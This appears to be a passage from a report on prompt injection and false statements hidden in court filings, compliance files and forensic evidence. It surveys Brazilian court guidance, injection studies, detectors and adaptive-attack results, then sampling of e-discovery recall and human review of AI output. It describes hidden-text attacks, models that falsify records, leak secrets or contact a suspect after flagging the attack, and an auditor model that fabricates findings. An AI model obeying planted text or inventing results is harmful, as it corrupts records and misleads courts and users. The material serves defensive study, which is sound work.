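Discovered attempts are an even poorer guide to how often the attack works. Most come to light because a tool flagged them or a person noticed them. The count would miss an instruction that a model followed without leaving a trace, so a long list of failed attempts is not evidence that attempts usually fail. Luis Felipe Salomão of the Superior Court of Justice told Bonin's magazine, Veja, that all the systems used in the court's daily work have barriers against this kind of fraud. The 40 filings cannot confirm that the barriers work. Researchers can measure success rates in controlled tests,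 where they plant the instructions themselves.

### What the two court systems did

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of most of the country's courts, approved guidance on 9 June 2026. CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) advises courts to treat every filing as untrusted data, and to prepare it in a separate program before a generative model sees it. The procedure would work roughly as follows:

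1. The program extracts the text and records each passage's size, colour, contrast, position and layer.
2. Text that a reader would normally see goes to the model, labelled as material from the case file.
3. The program sets aside suspicious text, such as white type or words outside the visible page, and records where it came from and why it was held back.
4. A person can review that text, and the court certifies in the case record that it found it.

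The note warns against deleting suspicious text without keeping a record. Doing so would protect the model but destroy evidence of misconduct, and the other party might never learn of the attempt. The judge decides what happens to the lawyer.

Old scans complicate the third step. Their OCR text is normally invisible too, so a program that flagged all invisible text would flag many legitimate documents. Comparing the text layer with the page image would work better, since a legitimate layer should roughly match the printed text. On badly scanned pages, however, OCR errors may make the two differ, and someone would have to check those pages.

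The CNJ also recommends filtering the tool's output. A filter can easily block a phrase such as "I grant the request", which a program meant only to summarise should not write. But a summary that plays down one party's best argument contains no forbidden words, and the note acknowledges that a summary can look impartial and still reflect a hidden instruction. It therefore recommends fixed formats in which important statements cite a page or passage in the file, and says that human review is also insufficient without such aids.

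Its advice on record-keeping could help answer the question the Parauapebas case leaves open. After an incident, a court should keep the original document, the versions of the model and its instructions, the settings, and the tool's input and output. Technical staff could then use these records to rerun the tool on the document with and without the hidden text and see whether the output changes.

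The CNJ wants courts to introduce these measures gradually, starting with the most exposed systems. It also wants a national register of judicial AI tools to record which ones read outside documents and what protection they have. Some courts have produced their own guidance. The Minas Gerais note treats hidden prompts as bad-faith litigation. CIJAC's *Nota Técnica* (2026), from the state courts of Acre, adopted that note in July, along with a federal court's security protocol.

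Connecticut's response consists mainly of Spader's order, which states that parties may not hide instructions to automated systems in their pleadings. As a trial court decision, it does not bind other judges, and the state's AI rule still does not mention hidden text. No search like the one at Brazil's Superior Court of Justice seems to have followed. Outsiders can do some of this checking, however. Koebler's newsroom downloaded Elliott's filings from the court's public website and found the hidden passages.

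## False claims and hidden instructions in compliance files and evidence

Most of the hidden text in the court filings consisted of instructions to a model. A false statement in a document can also mislead a model. The risk is greatest when the model uses the document to write an official record, because the false statement can then appear there as fact.

### Compliance records written from other people's documents

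*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested how easily planted text can corrupt compliance records that a language model writes. Companies need these records for regulators, customers and their own safety checks. For example, the European Union will soon require a digital product passport, a machine-readable description of a product, for nearly all goods sold there. The information is scattered across datasheets, notes and shipping papers, and language models can collect it much faster than people.

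The study, published in November 2026, gave each model six tasks:

- turning an industrial datasheet into structured data for a product passport
- summarising a chemical's hazards from the supplier's safety data sheet
- writing maintenance orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes
- extracting compliance details from a vendor's bid
- writing quality-control reports from inspectors' notes
- assigning customs codes and flagging restricted substances from shipping manifests

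The people who write these sources may gain from a false record. A vendor wants its bid to look compliant, and a shipper may want a restricted substance to go unnoticed. The team put the planted text either in the source document or at the end of the request to the model. A vendor can alter only its own document, because changing the request requires access to the company's software.

Each planted text was meant to override part of the task, suppress required information, replace a true value with a false one, break the required format, or reveal confidential information.

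The team tested GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and three small open-weight models from 2024 or earlier. The paper calls the Claude model 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Sonnet 5 in another, so it is unclear which version the results describe. Each of the five models wrote one source document per task, and the team edited these to make them realistic. The team ran 150 tests without planted text and 3,000 with it. The paper describes three versions of each attack, which would make 4,500 runs with planted text, but 3,000 fits only two.

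A program scored each attack by searching the output for telltale text. By this measure, 1,953 of the 3,000 attacks (65.1%) succeeded. That average depends heavily on the choice of models. Attacks succeeded between 83.8% and 89.7% of the time against the three small models, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet.

| Aim of the planted text | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Override the task | 0% | 30% |
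| Break the format | 1% | 46% |
| Reveal confidential information | 2% | 40% |
| Suppress information | 5% | about 63% |
| Replace a true value with a false one | 45% | 100% |

(The 63% follows from GPT-4o's overall average.)

Falsification was the most successful attack on every task. Watson and colleagues suggest that it looks like a normal request, since users often tell a model that a figure is wrong and needs correcting. Their falsification text asked the model to change something, whereas a dishonest supplier could put only the false figure in the datasheet. The experiment did not test this, but a model that copies its source accurately would repeat the false figure.

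The 45% for Claude Sonnet (54 of 120 attacks) may be too high. In one procurement run, Claude used the real price and added a warning that quoted the false one. If the program searched the whole output for the false price, it would have counted this correct response as a successful attack. The team also did not check the accuracy of the records written without planted text, so some apparent suppression may be ordinary omission.

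Noticing an attack did not always prevent harm. In another run, Claude warned that a section of the document looked suspicious but repeated the confidential reference number in the warning.

Attacks placed at the end of the request succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for those inside the document. The second figure is the better estimate of how often a supplier could manipulate these five models.

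A false record can do more damage than a false summary because other software may act on it without anyone reading it. If a customs record is missing its restricted-substance flag, the shipment may clear customs and the importer may have made a false declaration. If a hazard summary understates a chemical's danger, a warehouse may store it next to something it reacts with. The team's format rules prohibited extra fields, which can expose a malformed record, but a false value of the right type still passes such checks.

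### Why a filter for commands can miss a lie

A hidden false statement can mislead a model without any instruction. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a compliance report in Word format that contains a false claim to a security certification. Word does not display the claim in its normal view, but two common extraction programs pass it to the model as part of the report. Extraction can also omit visible text. If a manual states a pressure limit outside the main body of the file, a program that extracts only the body will drop it, and the model's summary will leave out a safety limit that any human reader would see.

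*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, October 2026), a study of digital forensics, distinguishes planted instructions from planted false statements. Forensic examiners search seized phones and computers for evidence. The suspect controlled the device until the police took it and could have prepared files for whoever would search it, but the examiner has to read them anyway.

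A manipulated file may contain planted instructions for the reader to obey or false statements for the reader to believe. False statements, such as an invented chat log or a changed timestamp, can fool a person as well as a model. The same sentence can also serve as both. If a note says that someone has already checked a file and found it irrelevant, an examiner will see a claim to verify, but a model may treat it as an order to skip the file.

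Many defences look only for instructions. DataSentinel, for instance, gives a model a small test task along with the document. If the model fails the task, the document probably contains an instruction that interfered with it. A false timestamp doesn't interfere, so DataSentinel lets it through.

Breitinger and colleagues demonstrated three attacks, each in a single run with gemma-4-12b, a small open-weight model. One disk contained two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note saying they showed a different animal. When the examiner asked for pictures of rhinoceroses, the model answered that there were none and cited the note. The forensic software passed files to the model only as text, so the model could not look at the photographs. The note also told the model to disregard the existing label, so the experiment does not show the effect of the false statement alone.

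In the other two runs, planted text led the model to write a false fault report to the examiner's computer and to contact an outside address, which could have alerted the suspect. Before making contact, the model identified the note as a possible attack but still complied. Other attempts failed, often because the model never opened the planted note. Larger models complied less often.

Other evidence suggests that false assurances can fail. Breitinger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Thornton in which planted comments claimed that the software had already been audited. The comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. But in July, *ALIBI* (2026) found that false comments tailored to the code suppressed correct reports of security flaws. Tailoring may explain the difference, because a general assurance gives a model no specific reason to change its analysis.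 If so, a supplier's statement that it complies with all applicable rules would be less dangerous than an invented test result.

### What each defence could stop

The table shows what five defences could do in principle against planted text.

| Defence | Hidden instruction | Visible instruction | Hidden false statement | Visible false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the document as untrusted | Sometimes | Sometimes | Unlikely | Unlikely |
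| Detecting instructions | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Comparing the text layer with the visible page | Usually | No | Only if it checks all the text | No |
| Converting the file to visible text | Usually | No | Usually | No |
| Checking claims against an independent source | If it changes a claim that someone checks | If it changes a claim that someone checks | If the source covers the claim | If the source covers the claim |

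Marking untrusted text is the defense that takes the fewest resources. One marking method, Spotlighting, cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2% in its developers' own 2024 tests, which Breitinger and colleagues cite.

A plain warning can help too. In *Too Easily Fooled?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models PDFs containing very easy arithmetic questions and instructions to answer them wrongly. When told to ignore such instructions, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still followed visible ones on a true-or-false question. The warning described the attack exactly, which a lawyer opening an unknown file could not do.

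Detectors are separate programs that look for instructions before or after the model reads the text. Most receive only the extracted text, without the colour, size and position that would show a passage was invisible. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) tested Meta's PromptGuard on extracted text alone in July 2026, and it found only 25.2% of the PDFs with hidden instructions. The paper's own detector, which also used the file's structure, found 971 of 973 and raised 78 false alarms on 1,946 harmless files.

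The false alarms are less worrying than they look. Half of the harmless files were control copies matched to the attacked ones, and the accuracy reported for the attacked files and their copies together implies that nearly all 78 false alarms came from these copies. But every file was a single computer-generated page, and the attacks did not adapt to the detector. In a separate test on one disguised type of attack, the detector rated the attacked file more suspicious than its harmless copy only 42% of the time, worse than chance.

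### When the attacker can practise

Those results come from fixed attacks, which were written without seeing how the defence responded. An adaptive attacker tries an attack, looks at the result and revises it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

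| Defence | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection | 2% | 96% |
| PromptGuard, Protect AI and Model Armor (detectors) | not given | over 90% |
| PIGuard (detector) | not given | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues also bypassed DataSentinel in every case. They held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The researchers still regard detectors as useful against unsophisticated attacks.

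Later tests show the same pattern, although the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), a June study of the small model Qwen3-4B, found that the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), from April, found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all eventually revealed every secret they held with only their default safety settings in place.

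These figures probably overstate the danger from an ordinary litigant, who files a document once and never sees how the other side's software responds. In the detector tests, the attacker even received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. But a commercial product may use the same instructions for every customer, so Breitinger and colleagues point out that someone could buy a copy and practise on it before planting anything.

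### Comparing and converting files

Comparing the text layer with the page works regardless of how someone hid the text. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that does this in three steps:

1. It searches the text layer for passages that resemble ten phrases typical of hidden instructions.
2. It makes an image of the part of the page where each passage should appear and runs OCR on it.
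3. It reports any suspicious words that are in the text layer but missing from the image.

The tool found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them. Murray had found many of these documents by searching the web for typical phrases, so the test is weak evidence that the tool can detect instructions in unusual wording. The tool also raised three false alarms among 3,257 conference papers. At that rate, a court would get about nine false alarms in 10,000 filings, but because this estimate rests on only three alarms, the true number could plausibly be from roughly 2 to 27.

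All three came from OCR errors, so scanned exhibits would probably cause more. The tool averaged 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, so one such laptop would take about eight days to process 10,000 filings of similar length.

With its default settings, PhantomLint would also miss the false certification in the Word report, because a claim about security doesn't resemble any of the ten phrases it searches for. Dropping the phrase search and comparing all the text would catch it, but would require more OCR and produce more false alarms. Murray's tests used fixed attacks, so it is unclear how the tool would perform against someone who had studied the phrase list.

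A firm can also give the model an image of each page instead of extracted text. Guo and colleagues checked screenshots of two of their files, and none of the six models could see the white text. However, in tests by Sun and colleagues, extracted text gave more accurate results than images on most business documents. Images may not hide all such text either, because software can sometimes read type too faint for a person to notice. Murray had to blur faint areas before running OCR for this reason.

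File conversion can remove hidden material before the model reads the document. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a design for public agencies that use a model to help score grant applications, since applicants might hide text that asks for a high score. The system would first record a hash of the original file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. It would then read every layer, including comments, metadata and earlier revisions, and keep only the visible text and section structure. A second hash would identify the converted version. The system would also screen for invisible characters and wording that resembles instructions, and list what it found in a report attached to the evaluation.

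The model would run in a protected area of the processor that signs a record of the file, the model, the scoring rules and the output. An unsuccessful applicant could then ask an auditor to confirm that the agency had used the declared model and had not secretly removed part of the application. The signature would not show that the score was fair or that the application's claims were true. Bicakci reports no measurements and accepts that no conversion can anticipate every way of hiding text.

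Conversion needs more care with legal documents than with grant applications. Comments and earlier revisions may be evidence, and a converter that drops a footer or the strikethrough on a deleted sum changes what the document means. A firm would have to keep the original and check that the converted text includes everything visible on the page.

### Limiting what planted text can do

The damage from planted text also depends on what the software does with the model's output. Hidden text in an uploaded document could make vLex's legal research tool, Vincent AI, show a fake login page that captured the user's password, according to *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* by the security company PromptArmor. vLex fixed the flaw before PromptArmor published its findings.

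In *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, an analysis for the law firm Jones Walker, Lee and Wood (2026) advise firms to rank AI tools by what they can execute. They also argue that screening documents before the model reads them is important, because checking the output can't show whose instructions the model followed. In the forensic experiments, cutting off the network would have stopped the message to the suspect, and a read-only setup would have stopped the false fault report. Neither would have prevented the wrong answer about the photographs, because reading the note was enough to mislead the model.

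### Checking the claim itself

Defences that check only a document's structure or whether it contains commands won't catch a visible false statement. A solver like LexGuard's would accept the statement if the model had extracted it as a fact. The remaining option is to compare the statement with evidence the document's supplier doesn't control. A company could look up a security certificate in the issuing body's register, or send a sample to a laboratory it chose. A datasheet and a safety data sheet from the same supplier aren't independent sources, because one person could have falsified both.

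Watson and colleagues recommend cross-checking for compliance records but did not test it. The best evidence for it comes from Breitinger and colleagues, who gave gemma-4-12b the photographs of the rhinoceroses. The model detected that the images contradicted the note. However, providing the images defeated the attack for only one of the two models they tried, so giving a model better evidence doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

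Ordinary software can do some of these comparisons more reliably than a language model. In the April 2026 tests of prompt injection defences, every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The only defence that held was a program that searched each response for the secret before the user saw it. It prevented all leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the attacker could adapt, because it had been given exactly what to look for. A program with access to a certificate register could likewise reject any certificate number that is not on it, however persuasive the supplier's document, but it could not judge whether "adequate ventilation" describes a factory accurately.

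Asking another model to find the planted text is riskier. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (September 2026), a model searched large batches of documents for words that researchers had planted. It found 4 of 144 and reported others that matched the absurd style of the real ones but appeared nowhere in the files. A simple text search for what the model reported would have exposed the inventions, but it could not have found the 140 that the model missed.

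## Measuring errors by sampling in litigation document review

Litigation lawyers have dealt with missed documents for more than a decade. US courts let them sort documents with software that makes mistakes, and the parties estimate the number of mistakes by checking random samples.

In a US civil case, each side can demand documents on stated subjects from the other. A company that receives a demand may have to search millions of emails, contracts and scanned letters for the small share that is relevant. Technology-assisted review (TAR) traditionally uses software that learns from lawyers' decisions on some documents and then ranks or sorts the rest. In 2012, New York magistrate judge Andrew Peck approved its use in what appeared to be the first such decision. In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale S.A.*, Peck (2015) called it "black letter law" that courts would permit a party to review its own documents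 this way.

In document review, recall is the share of relevant documents found, and precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant. A lawyer can easily measure precision by reading some of the selected documents, but recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many relevant documents the software discarded. The usual solution is an elusion test, which a federal court explained in the 2018 decision *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al.* A lawyer reads a random sample of the discarded documents, and the share that is relevant is the elusion rate.

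### From six documents to a recall figure

Suppose a review finds 3,600 relevant documents and discards 100,000 others. A lawyer reads a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents and finds that 6 are relevant.

1. The elusion rate is 6 ÷ 1,500 = 0.4%.
2. The discards therefore hold about 0.4% × 100,000 = 400 relevant documents.
3. Estimated recall is 3,600 ÷ (3,600 + 400) = 90%.

Six is a small count, and another random sample might easily have contained three or ten. The 95% interval for the number of missed documents runs from about 150 to 870. At the upper bound, recall is 3,600 ÷ 4,470, or roughly 80%, so a cautious lawyer would plan for 80% rather than 90%.

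An elusion rate means little without the number of relevant documents found. If the same review had found only 400 relevant documents, an elusion rate of 0.4% would mean it had missed half of the relevant documents in the collection.

### What one protocol does with unreadable files

In the Rio Tinto case, a dispute between two mining companies, the parties agreed on a protocol and Peck approved it. The main steps for the party handing over documents were:

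1. It may first remove documents with search terms, but it must disclose how many it removed and read a random sample of them.
2. Its lawyers read a random sample of the collection to estimate how common relevant documents are.
3. They train the software on documents they have coded, and disclose the estimated recall and precision.
4. The party counts the documents that the software can't evaluate, including those without machine-readable text, and people read all of them.
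5. Before handing anything over, the party reads a random sample of the documents the software set aside, and discloses how many were relevant and the recall this implies.

Each random sample had to be large enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a million documents, that means reading 2,395 of them.

The fourth step works well for scans that have no text layer, but it doesn't help with scans whose text layer is full of OCR errors, because the software can still rank them. If OCR turns "termination" into "tenn1nat10n" in a letter about a lease, the letter will probably get a low score and be discarded without being marked as unread. A keyword search for "termination" won't find it either.

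A newer protocol comes closer to covering these files. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a California case, the parties agreed in July 2026 on rules for review by generative AI. Each party must name the types of document it excludes from AI review and explain how it will review them instead. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists "poorly OCR'd Documents" among the examples. Someone still has to decide which scans are poor enough to exclude. A program could first flag scans with a high share of words not found in a dictionary, but this would miss wrong digits.

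### Bad scans among the discards

If 5,000 of the 100,000 discarded files are bad scans and 6% of those scans are relevant, the scans contain 300 of the missed documents. The other 95,000 files contain the remaining 100 or so.

| Discarded files | Number | Relevant | Expected in the sample | Expected relevant in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad scans | 5,000 | 300 | 75 | 4.5 |
| All others | 95,000 | 100 | 1,425 | 1.5 |
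| Total | 100,000 | 400 | 1,500 | 6 |

The overall estimate is still correct. The review found 3,600 relevant documents and missed about 400, so its recall was 90%. But three-quarters of the missed documents were bad scans, which made up a twentieth of the discards. If 200 of the documents it found were also bad scans, its recall was 40% on bad scans (200 of 500) and 97% on everything else (3,400 of 3,500). The 90% figure would badly mislead a party whose case depends on old signed contracts.

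A lawyer who sorted the sample by file type would probably notice that most of the six missed documents were scans. But the 75 scans in the sample are too few for a useful estimate. If 5 of them were relevant, the 95% interval for the number of relevant documents missed among all 5,000 scans would be about 110 to 740. A separate sample of 500 scans, 30 of them relevant, would narrow the interval to about 200 to 420.

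Damaged files therefore need their own sample, or a full reading if there are few enough. Whoever reads the sample needs to look at the page images, because a lawyer who sees only the extracted text has the same garbled words as the software and may well make the same mistake.

### Relevant documents that reviewers reject

In many reviews, the software only ranks the documents, and people read the highest-ranked ones and decide which are relevant. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a relevant document, the elusion test can't detect the error, because it samples only documents that nobody read.

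ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, works through a hypothetical case in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as not relevant, and leave 4 million unread. A sample of the unread documents, called an elusion sample, suggests that 80,000 of them are relevant, which gives a recall of 76%. Samples from the other two groups then show that 10% of the documents marked relevant were marked wrongly, as were 40% of those marked not relevant. The corrected recall is 37%. A 40% error rate among rejected documents is extreme, but a 2024 comparison that ACEDS cites found that elusion tests overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in a real review. In one instance, the elusion test gave 91% and the fuller method gave 55%.

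The fuller method comes from an antitrust case about chicken prices. The order by Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, requires random samples of 500 documents marked relevant, 500 that reviewers rejected and 2,000 that the software excluded. A lawyer who knows the case reads all 3,000 in one mixed set, without knowing which group each came from. The parties then scale up each result to the size of its group:

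Recall ≈ relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + relevant documents rejected + relevant documents never read)

Courts required the same three samples in litigation against Uber in 2024 and in litigation over insulin prices in April 2025. A party could apply the method to bad scans by sampling them as a fourth group.

The order describes a recall of 70% to 80%, measured this way, as consistent with an adequate review. But the figure isn't decisive, because the order also considers how important the missed documents are. For example, missing one letter that proves an agreement on prices matters more than missing ten more copies of a newsletter.

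### Language models as reviewers

A language model can work from written instructions instead of thousands of coded examples. *Beyond the Bar* describes the first study of this approach in a live case. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo received the kind of review protocol that lawyers already write for human reviewers.

The law firm Redgrave published the most detailed recent comparison in June 2026. It compared a review using Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, with one by 24 people using active learning, a form of TAR that keeps learning from reviewers' decisions. Both reviews covered 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry, a collection that Keeling, in *Results Are In*, says the team chose because it was difficult. A document counted as relevant only if it showed compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard for US rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. An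 expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without knowing either review's results, and found 73 relevant.

| | Relativity aiR | Reviewers with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from the sample | 224 | 120 |
| Of these, relevant according to the expert | 64 | 47 |
| Recall (95% interval) | 87.7% (78–94%) | 64.4% (52–75%) |
| Precision (95% interval) | 28.6% (23–35%) | 39.2% (30–48%) |
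| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

(The counts in the first two rows follow from the published percentages.)

The reviewers' own elusion test had put recall at 100%. The sample from the whole collection gave 64%, because most of the losses were documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. (ACEDS mistakenly attributes the 64% to aiR.)

The expert's answers were not perfect either. According to Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, the expert saw aiR's reasons for some documents and then changed ten decisions from not relevant to relevant. Redgrave didn't test whether aiR's reasons could also have changed decisions from relevant to not relevant.

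Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data in October and dispute that aiR did better. They helped develop continuous active learning, so they have an interest in the result. They mainly object that the two reviews were different tasks, since people made the final decisions in the active learning review and the AI made them in the aiR review. If the same reviewers had also filtered aiR's selections, its recall would have been about 60%, slightly below the 64% for active learning. Without human filtering in either review, recall would have been 97% for active learning and 88% for aiR.

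The 97% is less impressive than it looks because the active-learning software had sent 34,409 of the 45,004 documents (76%) to the reviewers. Without their filtering, its precision would have been only about 9%. A better comparison for aiR is a version that Cormack and Grossman trained on 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions. It roughly matched aiR's results and took eight seconds to train and run once the text had been prepared.

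They also measured how much two readers agreed, by dividing the number of documents that both marked relevant by the number that at least one marked relevant. The reviewers and the expert scored 0.32, which is normal for two sets of professionals. With a stricter cut-off, aiR and the expert scored 0.42. This is some evidence in aiR's favour, but the higher score may only mean that whoever wrote its prompt shared the expert's idea of relevance.

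The study found that, on one collection, a language model with good instructions did about as well as a large review team and took far less human time, but it had no clear advantage over older software that is cheap to run. The opioid litigation is also famous, so the model's training data may have included information about it. Neither the main results nor the reanalysis gives separate figures for bad scans, so the study can't show whether the model's recall drops on them.

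### Courts and the new tools

In January 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) found no authority declaring generative AI reasonable for deciding which documents are relevant. On 30 June, a California federal court ruled in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* on LinkedIn's plan to run search terms over its files and have aiR, a generative AI tool, review the documents that matched. The court treated aiR as another form of technology-assisted review (TAR) and rejected all the plaintiffs' objections, according to WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026). The court refused their request for error rates and elusion estimates because they had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced.

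When the files include bad scans, the other side may need the error rates to find the deficiency that would entitle it to them. Running search terms first makes the deficiency even harder to find, because a document whose search term was garbled in scanning never reaches the AI, so a sample of the AI's discards won't include it. The recall rates of the two stages also multiply. ACEDS gives the example of search terms with 50% recall followed by TAR with 70%, which together find only 35% of the relevant documents.

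Parties can avoid this by agreeing on disclosure in advance, as those in the Cerebras case did. Their protocol requires a random sample of the documents the AI discards and sets an expected maximum elusion rate of 3%. In the worked example, that rate would still allow 3,000 missed documents, for a recall of about 55%. A minimum recall would protect the other side better.

### One altered file, or a different collection

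A random sample gives a good estimate of how many errors there are, whatever caused them, but it is very unlikely to include any particular document. This matters when a firm uses a model to search documents that its opponent supplied. If the opponent has altered one damaging letter so that the model discards it, a sample of 1,500 from 100,000 discarded documents has a 1.5% chance of containing that letter. For a 95% chance, the firm would have to read 95,000 of them. Sampling works better against large-scale manipulation. If the opponent had altered 500 letters this way, the sample would contain seven or eight of them on average.

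Even when an altered document is in the sample, the person reading it may not notice a false date or hidden text. One court's *Discovery Related Order* (July 2026) requires the text file that accompanies each electronic document to include hidden content, comments and tracked changes where feasible. This preserves evidence, but it also passes hidden text to any model that reads the file. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) concerns tricking a model into marking documents as relevant, which an opponent could do to make reviewers read many useless documents.

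Results from a sample also apply only to the model and document collection that the firm tested. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* reports a June 2026 test by the vendor DecoverAI in which the most expensive of nine models ranked second to last. A hundred documents are too few to rank models that perform similarly, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more expensive replacement will do at least as well.

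A change in the documents can matter just as much. Ben Sexton of the legal services company JND, quoted on Relativity's blog, warns that figures from a sample are meaningful only if the sample represents the documents under review. Suppose another 20,000 bad scans arrive from a subsidiary after the elusion test, and the system discards them all. If 6% are relevant, as before, the system has missed another 1,200 relevant documents, and recall has fallen from 90% to 69%. The old sample doesn't reflect this drop because it included none of the new scans.

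After changing models, the firm can run the new model on documents its lawyers have already coded to check whether it still finds the relevant ones. Someone also has to read a fresh sample of the documents it marks as not relevant to learn what else it misses.

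## Human checking and the duties of those who rely on AI output

Most rules on AI in law rely on a person to read the output before anyone acts on it. Whether that person catches an error depends on its type. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules, separates errors of commission, such as an invented case, from errors of omission, such as a missing authority. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing in the output points to them, whereas a reviewer can look up an invented case.

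Bad input can cause both errors and omissions in a model's output. If OCR turned a price of $1,250,000 into $1,260,000, a reviewer can find the error by opening the page image. To catch a missing lease amendment that never reached the model, the reviewer has to know that the amendment exists or read the whole file.

People miss even errors that are easy to check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a lawyer filed invented authorities without noticing, and the trial court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later vacated.

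### Law students reviewing debt cases

No published experiment seems to have given lawyers or judges AI output that was wrong because of a bad scan or an altered document. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. A court can enter a default judgment when a defendant doesn't respond to a claim. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County reviews up to 30,000 default judgment requests in debt cases each year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. The files average 55 pages, and some are scans.

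The team built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements, such as whether the claim is within the time limit. It runs OCR on the file and retrieves the relevant pages. GPT-4.1 then picks out quotations and tables, and a program discards any it can't find in the file. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with links to the highlighted passages on the original pages.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed real cases, with up to ten minutes for each. A randomly chosen group saw the AI assistant's recommendations. The answer key was the majority judgment of three trained research assistants. The analysis covers 204 reviews per group, although 66 people with 12 cases each would have produced almost twice as many.

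| | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 88% | 93% | 94% |
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | not given | 75 |
| Sound items wrongly rejected | about 145 | not given | about 77 |
| Time per requirement | 49 seconds | not given | 37 seconds |

(Most of these figures follow from the published rates.)

The assistant made students faster and more accurate, but most of the accuracy gain came from rejecting fewer sound items. Missed defects fell only from 22 to 14. On one requirement, the debtor's address, students with the assistant found 12 of 19 defects, one fewer than students without it. The website also marked as satisfied any requirement a student hadn't reached after ten minutes, which may account for a few of the defects missed by the slower, unassisted group.

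Worledge and colleagues report that students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unassisted students had avoided. The assistant made about 104 mistakes, and the students using it made about 90. If those students corrected more than half of the assistant's mistakes, they must also have overruled dozens of its correct recommendations.

Overruling a tool helps most when the reviewer has information the tool lacks. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithmic risk scores, describes a study of 62 judges in which those who outperformed the algorithm seemed to make good use of details it didn't have, such as aggravating circumstances. For a damaged document, the page image gives the reviewer this kind of information.

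### Does seeing the source help?

The debt experiment can't settle this question, because every student who had the assistant also had its links to the source. It also has no separate results for scanned files. In a scan, the program can search for quotations only in the OCR text, so a date misread by the OCR would pass its check. The student would notice the error only by looking at the scanned page.

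Two other experiments suggest that it is better for readers to work from the document itself than from a summary. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI highlighting, AI summaries or no help. Highlighting cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026), in *Law or Flaw*, gave undergraduates either an excerpt from a court decision or an AI summary of it. Those with the summary could not answer the questions correctly or fully. Neither experiment tested whether readers notice a planted error, and highlighting could draw attention away from an important passage that the model missed.

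Telling people to check AI output is not enough. In *Borderline disaster*, a study at the University of Wollongong in Australia, law students were told to verify AI output and received feedback on their attempts, but many still submitted fabricated or inaccurate material. One of the researchers, Alimardani, attributes part of this to "verification drift", in which people who know a tool's limits gradually stop checking because its answers look polished (LSJ's *The Siren's Song of GenAI*).

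Revising work with AI can also make it worse. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a trial with about 100 law students in which AI revisions often improved weak memos but sometimes lowered the quality of strong ones.

Experts who read closely can find serious errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), a committee that included experienced judges marked judgments written by three models for a Polish qualifying exam. All three failed, with GPT-4.1 scoring highest at 37 out of 100. The committee found that GPT-4.1 had invented a problem in the case, and noted that the text looked legitimate until it was read carefully. Another language model also graded the answers, and its results differed substantially from the committee's.

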